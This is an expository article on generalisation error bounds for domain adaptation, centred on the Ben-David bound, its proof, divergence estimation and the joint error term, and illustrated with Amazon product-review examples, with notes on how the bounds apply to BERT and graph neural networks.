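# Generalisation error bounds for domain adaptation, and how far they apply to pre-trained neural networks and graph data

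## What problem do domain adaptation bounds address?

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with models whose training data and working data come from different distributions. A retailer may, for example, train a classifier on thousands of book reviews that people have labelled positive or negative, then apply it to kitchenware reviews, which nobody has labelled. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, called it impractical to label text for every domain of interest, and the Amazon reviews they gathered became a standard test for methods that try to work without labels in the new domain. A domain adaptation bound is a theorem that sets an upper limit on how often the retailer's classifier will be wrong about kitchenware reviews, in terms of quantities that the retailer can measure or is willing to assume.

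The choice of training data affects accuracy. On the Amazon reviews, *Unsupervised and Interpretable Domain Adaptation to Rapidly Filter Tweets for Emergency Services* (2020) reports that logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, classified 76.4% of kitchen reviews correctly after training on book reviews and 81.85% after training on electronics reviews. The retailer cannot calculate either figure without labelled kitchen reviews.

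### Domains, errors and hypothesis classes

A domain, as Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define it, is a pair: a distribution $D$ over inputs, and a labelling rule $f$ that gives, for each input, the probability that its label is 1. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model will be used. A classifier $h$, also called a hypothesis, assigns 0 or 1 to every input. Its source error is

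$$\varepsilon_S(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_S}\,|h(x) - f_S(x)|,$$

which is the probability that $h$ is wrong on a fresh example from the source domain. The target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ has the same form, with $D_T$ and $f_T$ in place of $D_S$ and $f_S$.

The hypothesis class is the set of classifiers the learning method can choose from. Ben-David and colleagues turned each review into counts of 1,600 frequent words and word pairs, and their hypothesis class contained every linear classifier on those counts. Such a classifier multiplies each count by a weight chosen during training and labels the review positive if the sum of the results passes a threshold.

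In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner has labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) surveys this setting. The retailer is in this position because it has many kitchen reviews but no labels for them. The reviews show how people write about kitchenware, which gives information about $D_T$, but not which wordings come from dissatisfied customers, so $f_T$ remains unknown.

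### The guarantee for a single distribution

Suppose first that the retailer only wants to classify more book reviews. Learning theory has well-developed generalisation bounds for this case, and domain adaptation bounds extend them.

Take one classifier, fixed before anyone looks at the sample. Its training error $\hat\varepsilon(h)$, the fraction of the $n$ training examples that it gets wrong, is an average of $n$ independent results whose expected value is the true error $\varepsilon(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that such an average strays from its expected value by more than $t$: it is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. But training picks a classifier because it did well on the sample, and the winner may owe part of its score to luck. The standard remedy is to ask that no classifier in the class strays by more than $t$. If the class has $|\mathcal{H}|$ members, the probability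 that at least one of them does so is at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ times the figure for one. Setting this product equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the bound in Kouw and Loog (2018), *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

$$\varepsilon(h) \le \hat\varepsilon(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

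With 1,600 reviews and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.034 for a single classifier and 0.074 for a class of a million. It grows with the number of classifiers in the class, but only through the logarithm of that number.

The statement fails with probability at most $\delta$ over the random draw of the training sample, and $1-\delta$ is its confidence level. At $\delta = 0.05$, at most one sample in twenty is so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.001 raises the term for a single classifier only from 0.034 to 0.049.

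Independent sampling, which means that drawing one example does not change the probabilities for the next, matters more. If 40 customers wrote all 1,600 reviews, each with a consistent vocabulary and temperament, the sample would contain much less information than 1,600 independent reviews, and Hoeffding's inequality would not apply.

Linear classifiers pose a further difficulty because there are infinitely many of them, which makes $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way round this in 1971, in work that *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes as pioneering. Many classifiers label a finite sample identically, so one can count the distinct labellings instead of the classifiers. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight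 lines in a plane can split three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For linear classifiers on 1,600 counts, it is 1,601.

*Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* points out that some classes with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension, so VC dimension is not simply a count of parameters. An infinite VC dimension rules out a guarantee of this kind. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a class flexible enough to memorise any training set. Such a class can always reach zero training error, so a low training error is no evidence of low error on new examples.

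For a class of finite VC dimension $d$, *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* gives a version with explicit constants. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no classifier's training error differs from its true error by more than

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{d\,(1 + \ln(2n/d)) + \ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For the review classifier, with $d = 1{,}601$, $n = 1{,}600$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this works out at about 1.30.

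### Vacuous bounds

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound of 1.30 gives no information about the classifier, although the theorem behind it is still correct. A bound of 1 or more is called vacuous. This one is vacuous because a class with VC dimension 1,601 may be able to fit any labelling of 1,600 reviews.

More data would reduce $\eta$, but slowly. A sample of 340,000 reviews, about the size of the full Amazon collection, would bring it down to 0.18, and reaching 0.10 would take about 1.35 million. The value of $\eta$ is this large partly because the formula has to hold for every possible distribution, including the least favourable one. Real reviews presumably follow a much more favourable distribution, so the true gap between training error and error on new reviews is probably far smaller than $\eta$.

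A bound below 1 is not vacuous, but it can still be too weak to be useful. If half the reviews are negative, tossing a coin gives an error rate of 0.5, so a bound of 0.7 is no help. If only a fifth are negative, a program that labels every review positive has an error rate of 0.2, and a useful bound would have to be lower than that.

### What fails when the distribution changes

If the retailer uses the classifier on kitchenware reviews, the target error is the error on those reviews. Hoeffding's inequality concerns the distance between an average and its expected value. The expected value of the training error on book reviews is the source error, which is a different quantity from the target error. Kouw and Loog, in their 2018 introduction, conclude that the standard bound does not hold across domains. More book reviews would make the estimate of the source error more precise but would not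 change the target error. A classifier could label every book review correctly and every kitchenware review incorrectly without contradicting any of the theorems above.

A bound on the target error therefore needs some assumption about how the two domains are related. The Ben-David bound uses the source error, a measure of how different the domains are, and a term for how well a single classifier could perform on both. Other bounds make different assumptions about the relationship. Kouw and Loog state in their 2019 review that, in practice, one has to assume such conditions hold without verifying them, so every adaptive classifier fails on some problem.

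Which assumption is reasonable depends on how the domains differ. Researchers distinguish three basic kinds of shift.

Under **covariate shift**, the inputs have different distributions in the two domains, but the labelling rule is the same. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, give the example of product reviews, where those of kitchen appliances contain words such as "sturdy" and "malfunctioning" and those of DVDs contain "thrilling" and "hilarious". "Sturdy" would be praise in either domain, but a classifier trained on DVD reviews makes errors on appliance reviews because the word was too rare in its training data for it to learn a good weight.

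Under **label shift**, class frequencies differ between domains, but the reviews within each class look alike across domains. In the full Amazon data, Glorot and colleagues count 12.08% negative reviews in the training examples for books and 20.96% in those for kitchenware. Suppose that the phrase "sent it back" occurs in 30% of negative reviews and 3% of positive ones in both domains. By Bayes' rule, a review with that phrase is negative with probability 58% for books and 73% for kitchenware. A classifier with the right threshold for books will therefore label too few kitchenware reviews negative. The smaller benchmark version of the data, which most experiments use, has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews per domain, so results on it don't test how well a method handles label shift.

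**Conditional shift** occurs when the probability of a label given the input differs between the domains. Ben-David and colleagues reprint a favourable book review by a reader who could not finish the novel without tears, but a review that mentions tears over a food processor is unlikely to be favourable. Kouw and Loog, who call this concept shift, add a medical example in which doctors widen the definition of a "complication" after the training data are collected, so the correct labels change even though the patients do not. They note that when only the labelling rule changes, adaptation is impossible without labelled target data, because unlabelled examples look the same as before.

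Real pairs of domains usually mix all three. In the "sent it back" calculation, for example, a change in class frequencies also changes the probability of a label given the input.

### Guarantee, predictor, explanation

People put domain adaptation bounds to three uses, and success in one of them implies little about the others.

The most demanding use of a bound is as a guarantee. The retailer installs the classifier because the bound shows that its error rate on kitchenware is at most, say, 15%, except with probability $\delta$. The bound must therefore be well below 1, and the retailer must be able to compute each term from available data or have good reason to believe an assumption about it. A term that requires labelled kitchenware reviews makes the bound unusable as a guarantee, at least in the unsupervised setting, where the retailer has no such labels.

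A predictor only has to rise and fall with the target error. Electronics reviews turned out to be a better source than book reviews for the kitchen classifier, by about five percentage points. A quantity that ranked the two correctly in advance, from unlabelled reviews, would be valuable even if its value were 3, which is impossible for an error rate. Researchers can test a predictor by computing it for many pairs of domains, or many models, and checking whether it follows the measured target error. Ben-David and colleagues used their theory this way in their experiment on reviews, after saying that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

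Using a bound to explain transfer means claiming that transfer works because certain terms in the bound are small, not just that those terms correlate with target error. Proving the theorem does not establish this. A bound of 1.30 holds for both a classifier that transfers perfectly and one that fails, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Better evidence comes from changing the training to shrink one term, holding the others steady if possible, and checking whether the target error falls. A term that predicts target error well can still fail this test. For example, the distance between two domains might correlate with target error only because both depend on how much vocabulary the domains share.

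### Pre-trained networks

The classical bounds were developed for linear classifiers on word counts. Practitioners now mostly start from a pre-trained network, which is a neural network whose weights have already been fitted to a large, general body of data, often through a task that needs no human labels. For example, BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, was trained largely to fill in hidden words. *UDALM* (Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2021) applies the base version of BERT to the Amazon reviews, and reports that it has 12 layers and 110 million weights and was trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. This version of BERT turns a text into 768 numbers, called the text's features or representation.

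The retailer can fine-tune such a network or use it frozen, with its weights unchanged. If the network is frozen, training fits only a linear head, which is a linear classifier on the 768 features. In an early example of this approach, Glorot and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct unlabelled reviews from corrupted copies, then fitted a linear classifier to its features. With a frozen BERT, the hypothesis class has VC dimension 769, and the formula for $\eta$ gives 1.08 for 1,600 labelled reviews, which is smaller than before but still vacuous.

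Fine-tuning continues training all the weights along with the head, so the class now contains every classifier that the 110 million weights can express. In *A Two-Stage Framework with Self-Supervised Distillation For Cross-Domain Text Classification* (2023), BERT classified 91.86% of kitchen reviews correctly after fine-tuning on book reviews alone. Its target error was roughly two thirds lower than that of logistic regression, which classified 76.4% correctly in a separate study. A bound that depends on the class only through its richness would have been higher for BERT, because its class is much richer.

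### Graph neural networks

Some data come as a graph, a set of nodes with links between them. A shop's products form one if a link joins any two products that customers often buy together. The rows of a relational database form another, since an order refers to a customer and to the products in it. A graph neural network computes features for each node by repeatedly combining them with those of its neighbours. In a simple version, one layer replaces the feature vector $z_v$ of node $v$ with

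$$z_v' = \sigma\!\left(W_1 z_v + W_2\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} z_u\right),$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, training determines the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. After two layers, a node's features depend on its neighbours' neighbours, and after $k$ layers on everything within $k$ steps.

In node classification, each example is a node, such as a product to be assigned to a category, and the nodes often all belong to one graph. Linked nodes share information by construction, so they are not independent samples, even without a change of domain. In graph classification, each example is a whole graph. To predict whether a molecule is toxic, the network computes features for every atom, averages or sums them into a single vector and passes that vector to a prediction head. The atoms within a molecule depend on one another, but the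 molecules can be sampled independently. If they are, the single-distribution guarantee still applies, where $n$ is the number of molecules.

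## How does the Ben-David bound work, term by term?

The Ben-David bound limits a classifier's target error by the sum of three terms: the source error, half of a divergence that measures how differently the two domains distribute their inputs, and the joint error λ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, published a first version in 2006. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, corrected it a year later, and Ben-David and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2010. In that form, every classifier $h$ in the hypothesis class satisfies

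$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

The middle term of the bound is an unusual divergence, and the reason for using it is easiest to see from a simpler bound without it.

### A first bound, from total variation

The most familiar measure of the difference between two distributions is the total variation distance,

$$d_1(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{B}\,\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_{D_S}[B] - \Pr\nolimits_{D_T}[B]\bigr|.$$

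The supremum, written sup, is the largest value that the difference reaches or approaches as $B$ ranges over all sets of inputs to which the distributions give a probability. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that have no inputs in common. Theorem 1 of the 2010 paper uses it to bound the target error:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + \min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{D_S}|f_S - f_T|,\; \mathbb{E}_{D_T}|f_S - f_T|\bigr\}.$$

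The proof turns the source error into the target error in two steps. Replacing the source's labelling rule $f_S$ with $f_T$ changes the error by at most the average of $|f_S - f_T|$ over source inputs. Replacing source inputs with target inputs then changes it by at most $d_1$. (Half of $d_1$ would be enough, because the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than the largest change in the probability of a single set.) Reversing the steps gives the average of $|f_S - f_T|$ over target inputs instead, and the theorem uses the smaller of the two averages.

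Ben-David and colleagues give two reasons for not stopping at $d_1$. The first is that no finite sample gives a reliable estimate of it for arbitrary distributions. Suppose the retailer compares 5,000 book reviews with 5,000 kitchenware reviews, and no two reviews are identical. The set of exactly those 5,000 book reviews has a frequency of 1 in the first sample and 0 in the second, so the estimated distance is 2. But the estimate would also be 2 if both samples had come from the book department.

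A better estimation method would not solve the problem. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, cite a theorem of Batu and colleagues that some pairs of distributions over $n$ possible inputs have a total variation distance of at least 1/3, yet no test is likely to detect any difference until the samples contain on the order of $n^{2/3}$ inputs. If a review is recorded only as which of 1,600 words it contains, there are $2^{1600}$ possible inputs, and $n^{2/3}$ is about $2^{1067}$.

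The other reason is that total variation includes differences that no classifier in the class could detect. Kifer and colleagues give the example of two distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5, but have a total variation distance of 0.2. Similarly, kitchenware reviews might have an even number of letters slightly more often than book reviews. This would increase $d_1$ but would not affect a linear classifier on word counts.

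### Counting only the differences that classifiers can detect

Kifer and colleagues wanted to detect when the distribution behind a stream of data has changed. They kept the formula for total variation but let the user choose which sets $B$ to consider, and called the result the A-distance, after the chosen family of sets $\mathcal{A}$. Someone monitoring pollution across a region, for example, might choose circles or rectangles on the map.

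In domain adaptation, the hypothesis class supplies the sets. Write $I(h)$ for the set of inputs that $h$ labels 1. The H-divergence is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \bigl|\Pr\nolimits_{D_S}[I(h)] - \Pr\nolimits_{D_T}[I(h)]\bigr|.$$

The divergence term can never exceed the total variation distance, because it compares the two distributions on fewer sets. If the hypothesis class has a finite VC dimension, the divergence estimated from samples converges to the true value at a rate that does not depend on the number of possible inputs.

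The bound needs a slightly different family of sets. A classifier's error depends on where it disagrees with the correct labels, and the proof approaches this by asking where it disagrees with another classifier in the class. The HΔH-divergence therefore uses the sets on which two classifiers give different labels:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \bigl|\Pr\nolimits_{D_S}[h \ne h'] - \Pr\nolimits_{D_T}[h \ne h']\bigr|.$$

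The two divergences can differ considerably. Suppose each classifier labels a real number 1 if it lies above some threshold and 0 otherwise. Each $I(h)$ is a half-line, and each disagreement set is the interval between two thresholds. If source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs are uniform on [0.25, 0.75], the probability of a half-line differs by at most 0.25 between the domains, so the H-divergence is 0.5. The interval from 0.25 to 0.75 has probability 0.5 in the source and 1 in the target, a difference of 0.5, so the HΔH-divergence is 1.

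### The proof

Let $h^*$ be the classifier with the smallest sum of source and target error in the class. That sum is the joint error, $\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)$. Let $\varepsilon_S(h, h')$ be the probability that $h$ and $h'$ disagree on a source input, and $\varepsilon_T(h, h')$ the same probability for a target input.

The proof relies on the triangle inequality for classification error. For any three labelling rules, $\varepsilon(f_1, f_2) \le \varepsilon(f_1, f_3) + \varepsilon(f_3, f_2)$, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ can only differ on an input if at least one of them differs from $f_3$ there. The argument then takes five lines:

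$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_T(h) &\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h, h^*) \\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h, h^*) + \bigl|\varepsilon_T(h, h^*) - \varepsilon_S(h, h^*)\bigr| \\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h, h^*) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) \\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) \\
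&= \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.
\end{aligned}$$

Line 1 is the triangle inequality on the target domain, because if $h$ is wrong, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. Line 2 replaces their rate of disagreement on the target with the rate on the source, plus the gap between the two rates. Line 3 replaces that gap with half the divergence, which is the largest such gap for any pair of classifiers and so is at least as large as the gap for $h$ and $h^*$. Line 4 applies the triangle inequality again, on the source, and line 5 collects the two errors of $h^*$ into λ.

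The 2006 bound by Ben-David and colleagues mistakenly uses the H-divergence at line 3. A class of two classifiers shows the problem. One labels a review positive if it contains "great", and the other if it contains "recommend". Suppose each word occurs in half of the reviews in both domains, but the two always occur together in the source and never together in the target. Each set $I(h)$ then has probability 0.5 in both domains, so the H-divergence is 0. If "recommend" gives the correct label everywhere, λ is also 0, and the "great" classifier has a source error of 0. The 2006 bound therefore implies that its target error is 0, but it is actually 1. Blitzer and colleagues corrected the bound in a footnote, using half the HΔH-divergence. This is 1 in the example, because the two classifiers never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target, so the corrected bound holds.

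Ben-David and colleagues already had most of the rest of the theory in 2006, including the three-term structure, the assumption that λ is small and the method of estimating the divergence with a trained classifier. They stated the bound for a fixed representation of the inputs and assumed that both domains have the same labelling rule. The 2010 version allows the labelling rules to differ.

### From distributions to samples

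The retailer has samples of reviews, not the distributions themselves. Suppose there are $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each domain, and let $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ be the divergence between the two samples, with frequencies in place of probabilities. Theorem 2 of the 2010 paper states that for a class of VC dimension $d$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

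$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, \hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

The square root term allows for the possibility that the samples look more alike than the domains are. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label the $2m'$ inputs in at most about $(2m')^d$ ways, so pairs of classifiers can produce at most about $(2m')^{2d}$ disagreement sets. The logarithm of that number is the $2d\log(2m')$ under the root. The factor of 4 could be reduced to 2, because it comes from a lemma about the whole divergence and the bound contains only half the divergence.

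The theorem still contains the true source error. To replace it with the training error, the retailer has to add a term like $\eta$ from the single-distribution guarantee and split $\delta$ between the two bounds.

### An example with thresholds

Let source inputs be uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs uniform on [0.5, 1.5], and let the classifiers again be thresholds. The interval from 0 to 0.5 has probability 0.5 in the source and 0 in the target. No interval has a larger difference, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5.

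Suppose the true threshold is 0.6 in both domains and the classifier uses 0.5. It mislabels the inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, which make up a tenth of each domain, so its error is 0.1 in both. A classifier with threshold 0.6 makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0. The bound is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.6. Theorem 1 uses the full total variation distance, which is 1 here, and gives a vacuous bound of 1.1.

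Now suppose the target's true threshold moves to 0.9. A classifier trained on plenty of source data will use 0.6, which gives a source error of 0. On the target it mislabels everything between 0.6 and 0.9, an error of 0.3. Any threshold $t$ between 0.6 and 0.9 has a source error of $t - 0.6$ and a target error of $0.9 - t$, which add up to 0.3. Thresholds outside that range have a larger total, so λ is 0.3 and the bound is 0 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

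| True threshold (source, target) | Classifier's threshold | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Bound | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first two rows, the bound is 0.5 too high, entirely because of line 3 of the proof. In the first row, $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, an interval with the same probability in both domains. The difference between their disagreement rates in the two domains is therefore 0, but line 3 replaces it with the largest such difference for any pair of thresholds, which is 0.5.

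This largest gap is the right figure for the classifier in the third row. With a threshold of 1.5, the classifier labels every input 0 and is wrong on 40% of the source and 90% of the target, exactly as the bound allows. No sensible training method would choose it when thresholds with a source error near 0 are available, but Theorem 2 applies one divergence to the whole class, so that divergence has to be large enough for the worst classifier.

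Sampling loosens the bound further. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, the smallest of any nontrivial class, but with 1,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term still adds 0.55. This would raise the bound in the first row to about 1.15. With 100,000 inputs from each domain, the term adds 0.07.

### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

Computing the H-divergence between two samples requires finding the set $I(h)$ whose frequency differs most between them. Ben-David and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2 that this is the same task as training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples.

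Mark every source example 1 and every target example 0, and take any classifier $h$. If it outputs 1 on a fraction $p$ of the source sample and a fraction $q$ of the target sample, it is wrong on $1-p$ of the source examples and $q$ of the target examples. The samples are of equal size, so its overall error is $\mathrm{err}(h) = (1 - p + q)/2$, which rearranges to $p - q = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{err}(h)$. But $p - q$ is the difference in the frequency of $I(h)$ between the samples. The largest difference therefore belongs to the classifier with the smallest error, and

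$$\hat d_{\mathcal{H}} = 2\Bigl(1 - 2\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathrm{err}(h)\Bigr).$$

The lemma assumes that the class contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, which covers cases where $q$ is larger than $p$. The estimate is 0 when the best domain classifier has an error of 0.5, which is chance level, and 2 when it separates the samples perfectly. In the threshold example, the best rule labels every input above 0.5 as target. This misclassifies half of the source inputs and none of the target inputs, so the error is 0.25 and the estimate is 1, which is the correct H-divergence.

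The formula requires the classifier in the class with the fewest errors, and training rarely guarantees finding it. For linear classifiers, finding it is NP-hard, which means no known method does so efficiently in every case. Practitioners instead minimise a smoother measure of error and put the resulting classifier's error into the formula to get the proxy distance.

If training doesn't find the best domain classifier, the proxy distance underestimates $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}}$. Suppose the best linear classifier could tell book reviews from kitchenware reviews with an error of 10%, but training finds one with an error of 15%. Half the divergence then comes out as 0.7 instead of 0.8. Each percentage point of extra error lowers the computed bound by 0.02.

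The bound also needs the HΔH-divergence, which for linear classifiers is at least as large as the H-divergence. (One linear classifier labels every input 0, and $h$ disagrees with it exactly on $I(h)$.) A computed bound can therefore be too low for two separate reasons, and the true target error may lie above it. Ben-David and colleagues warned in 2006, and again in 2010, that their estimate did not give a valid upper bound. The proxy distance cannot support a guarantee, but it can still be a good predictor of target error, and it rose with the error in the review experiments.

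The divergence estimate can also be too high. A linear classifier on 1,600 counts may perfectly separate two samples of a few hundred reviews even if both came from the book department. The bound still holds in that case, but it is too loose to be useful.

The result also depends on the choice of class. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, plot a source and a target sample that are mixed together in the plane. A linear classifier could not tell them apart, but a non-linear one could do so fairly well, so the divergence was low for the linear class and high for the non-linear one. Enlarging the class cannot lower the divergence, because it adds sets on which the two distributions can differ, and it cannot raise λ, because it adds candidates for $h^*$.

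### Why the joint error stays unknown

In both versions of the threshold example, the retailer would have the same labelled source examples, and unlabelled target inputs drawn from the same distribution. Only the target's labelling rule differs, yet λ is 0 in one version and 0.3 in the other, so λ cannot be calculated from those data. Redko and colleagues call λ the non-estimable term.

Labelled target data would make it possible to estimate λ, but would also make the bound unnecessary. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of this data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. Even with just 1,600 labelled kitchenware reviews kept out of training, the retailer could measure a finished classifier's target error to within 0.034 by Hoeffding's inequality, without using any book reviews.

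In practice, researchers assume that λ is small. For reviews, the argument is that one classifier could serve every department by giving high weights to favourable words and low weights to unfavourable ones. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible in their experiments for this reason. The assumption is plausible for reviews, but it depends on the target labels, which the retailer doesn't have.

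If the assumption is wrong, the consequences can be serious. Because λ is the smallest possible sum of the two errors, every classifier satisfies $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) \ge \lambda$, and so

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \ge \lambda - \varepsilon_S(h).$$

When λ is 0.3 and the source error is 0, the target error must be at least 0.3, which is its actual value in the second row of the table. Training that reduces the source error raises this lower limit.

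Source data can be informative about the target even when λ is large. Blitzer and colleagues mention the case in which every label is reversed in the target domain. If the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, λ is 1, but anyone who knew about the reversal could train on the source and reverse the predictions.

λ can be large even under covariate shift, where both domains share one labelling rule. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) gives a counterexample, which the survey by Redko and colleagues reproduces. It uses 1,000 evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points belong to the source and have label 0, and the even-numbered points belong to the target and have label 1. Any interval contains almost equal numbers of both, so half the HΔH-divergence for thresholds is only 0.002. A classifier that labels everything 0 is always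 right on the source and always wrong on the target, and λ is at least 0.998. A single rule labels all 1,000 points correctly, but its labels alternate from one point to the next, which no threshold can reproduce.

The same work proves that neither the divergence nor λ can be dropped from the bound. For thresholds and many other hypothesis classes, adaptation under covariate shift is not guaranteed to succeed if only one of the two terms is small. In either case, there are domains for which any method, given any amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data, will have a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 under some labelling rule. These are worst cases, and adaptation can still succeed when a term is large, as the first row of the table shows.

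David and colleagues also considered reweighting the source examples so that they resemble the target inputs more closely. They found pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data where this greatly improves the result in one task and ruins it in the other.

Finally, λ includes the label noise from both domains. If 5% of reviews in each domain are randomly mislabelled, every classifier has an error of at least 0.05 in each, so λ is at least 0.1. Even if the two domains are identical, and the target error therefore equals the source error, the bound is at least 0.1 higher than that error.

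### Adding some labelled target data

The retailer might pay someone to label a few hundred kitchenware reviews. A natural way to use them is to minimise a weighted average of the two training errors,

$$\hat\varepsilon_\alpha(h) = \alpha\,\hat\varepsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\varepsilon_S(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the target. Blitzer and colleagues gave a first bound for this method, and Theorem 3 of the 2010 paper restates it with larger constants. Let $m$ be the total number of labelled examples and $\beta$ the fraction from the target. Let $\hat h$ be the classifier that minimises $\hat\varepsilon_\alpha$, and $h_T^*$ the best classifier in the class for the target. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

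$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le{}& \varepsilon_T(h_T^*) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2(m+1)) + 2\log(8/\delta)}{m}} \\
&+ 2(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(8/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda\right).
\end{aligned}$$

The expression in the large brackets is the total divergence, $A$. It appears because the learner minimises the weighted error rather than the target error. These errors differ by $(1-\alpha)\,|\varepsilon_S(h) - \varepsilon_T(h)|$, and the argument behind Theorem 2 shows that this is at most $(1-\alpha)A$. The proof converts between the two errors once for $\hat h$ and once for $h_T^*$, which gives the factor of 2.

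The other added term is the sampling error. Its first square root equals 1 when $\alpha = \beta$, which gives every example the same weight, and is larger for any other choice. With 100 target examples and 1,900 source examples, the square root is 2.3 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The estimate is then as precise as one from 380 equally weighted examples, because the 100 target examples carry half the weight.

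Raising $\alpha$ thus reduces the cost of the divergence but usually increases the sampling error. To find the best value, Ben-David and colleagues simplify the sampling term by dropping its constants and logarithms, which leaves $\sqrt{d/m}$ in place of the second square root. Let $m_T = \beta m$ be the number of labelled target examples, and let $D^2 = d/A^2$. The best weight is 1 if $m_T \ge D^2$ and otherwise

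$$\alpha^* = \beta + \beta(1-\beta)\sqrt{\frac{m}{D^2 - \beta(1-\beta)\,m}}.$$

To see why the cut-off is at $D^2$, suppose the retailer starts with all the weight on the target and shifts a small amount $w$ to the source. This lowers the simplified sampling error by about $w\sqrt{d/m_T}$ and adds $wA$ for the divergence. The shift lowers the bound only if $\sqrt{d/m_T}$ is larger than $A$, so $m_T$ must be smaller than $d/A^2$, which equals $D^2$.

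For linear classifiers on 1,600 counts, $d$ is 1,601. With a total divergence of 0.715, which Blitzer and colleagues estimated between DVD and clothing reviews, the cut-off is about 3,130 labelled target examples. Above the cut-off, the simplified bound is lowest when training ignores the source data, even if there is an infinite amount of it. Below the cut-off, the target's weight rises gradually as target examples are added. With 2,500 source examples, the formula gives the target a weight of 7% for 100 target examples, 53% for 1,000 and 91% for 2,500.

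Ben-David and colleagues describe a second transition, below which a source sample is too small to be worth using. Their formula does not quite support this. Whenever $m_T$ is below $D^2$, $\alpha^*$ is below 1, so even a very small source sample gets some weight, though very little.

The cut-off of 3,130 also depends heavily on the simplification. Restoring the constants and logarithms of Theorem 3, while keeping the total divergence at 0.715, raises it to more than 300,000. The general pattern is more credible than the number, and in the review experiments the $\alpha$ that minimised the simplified bound gave a low test error.

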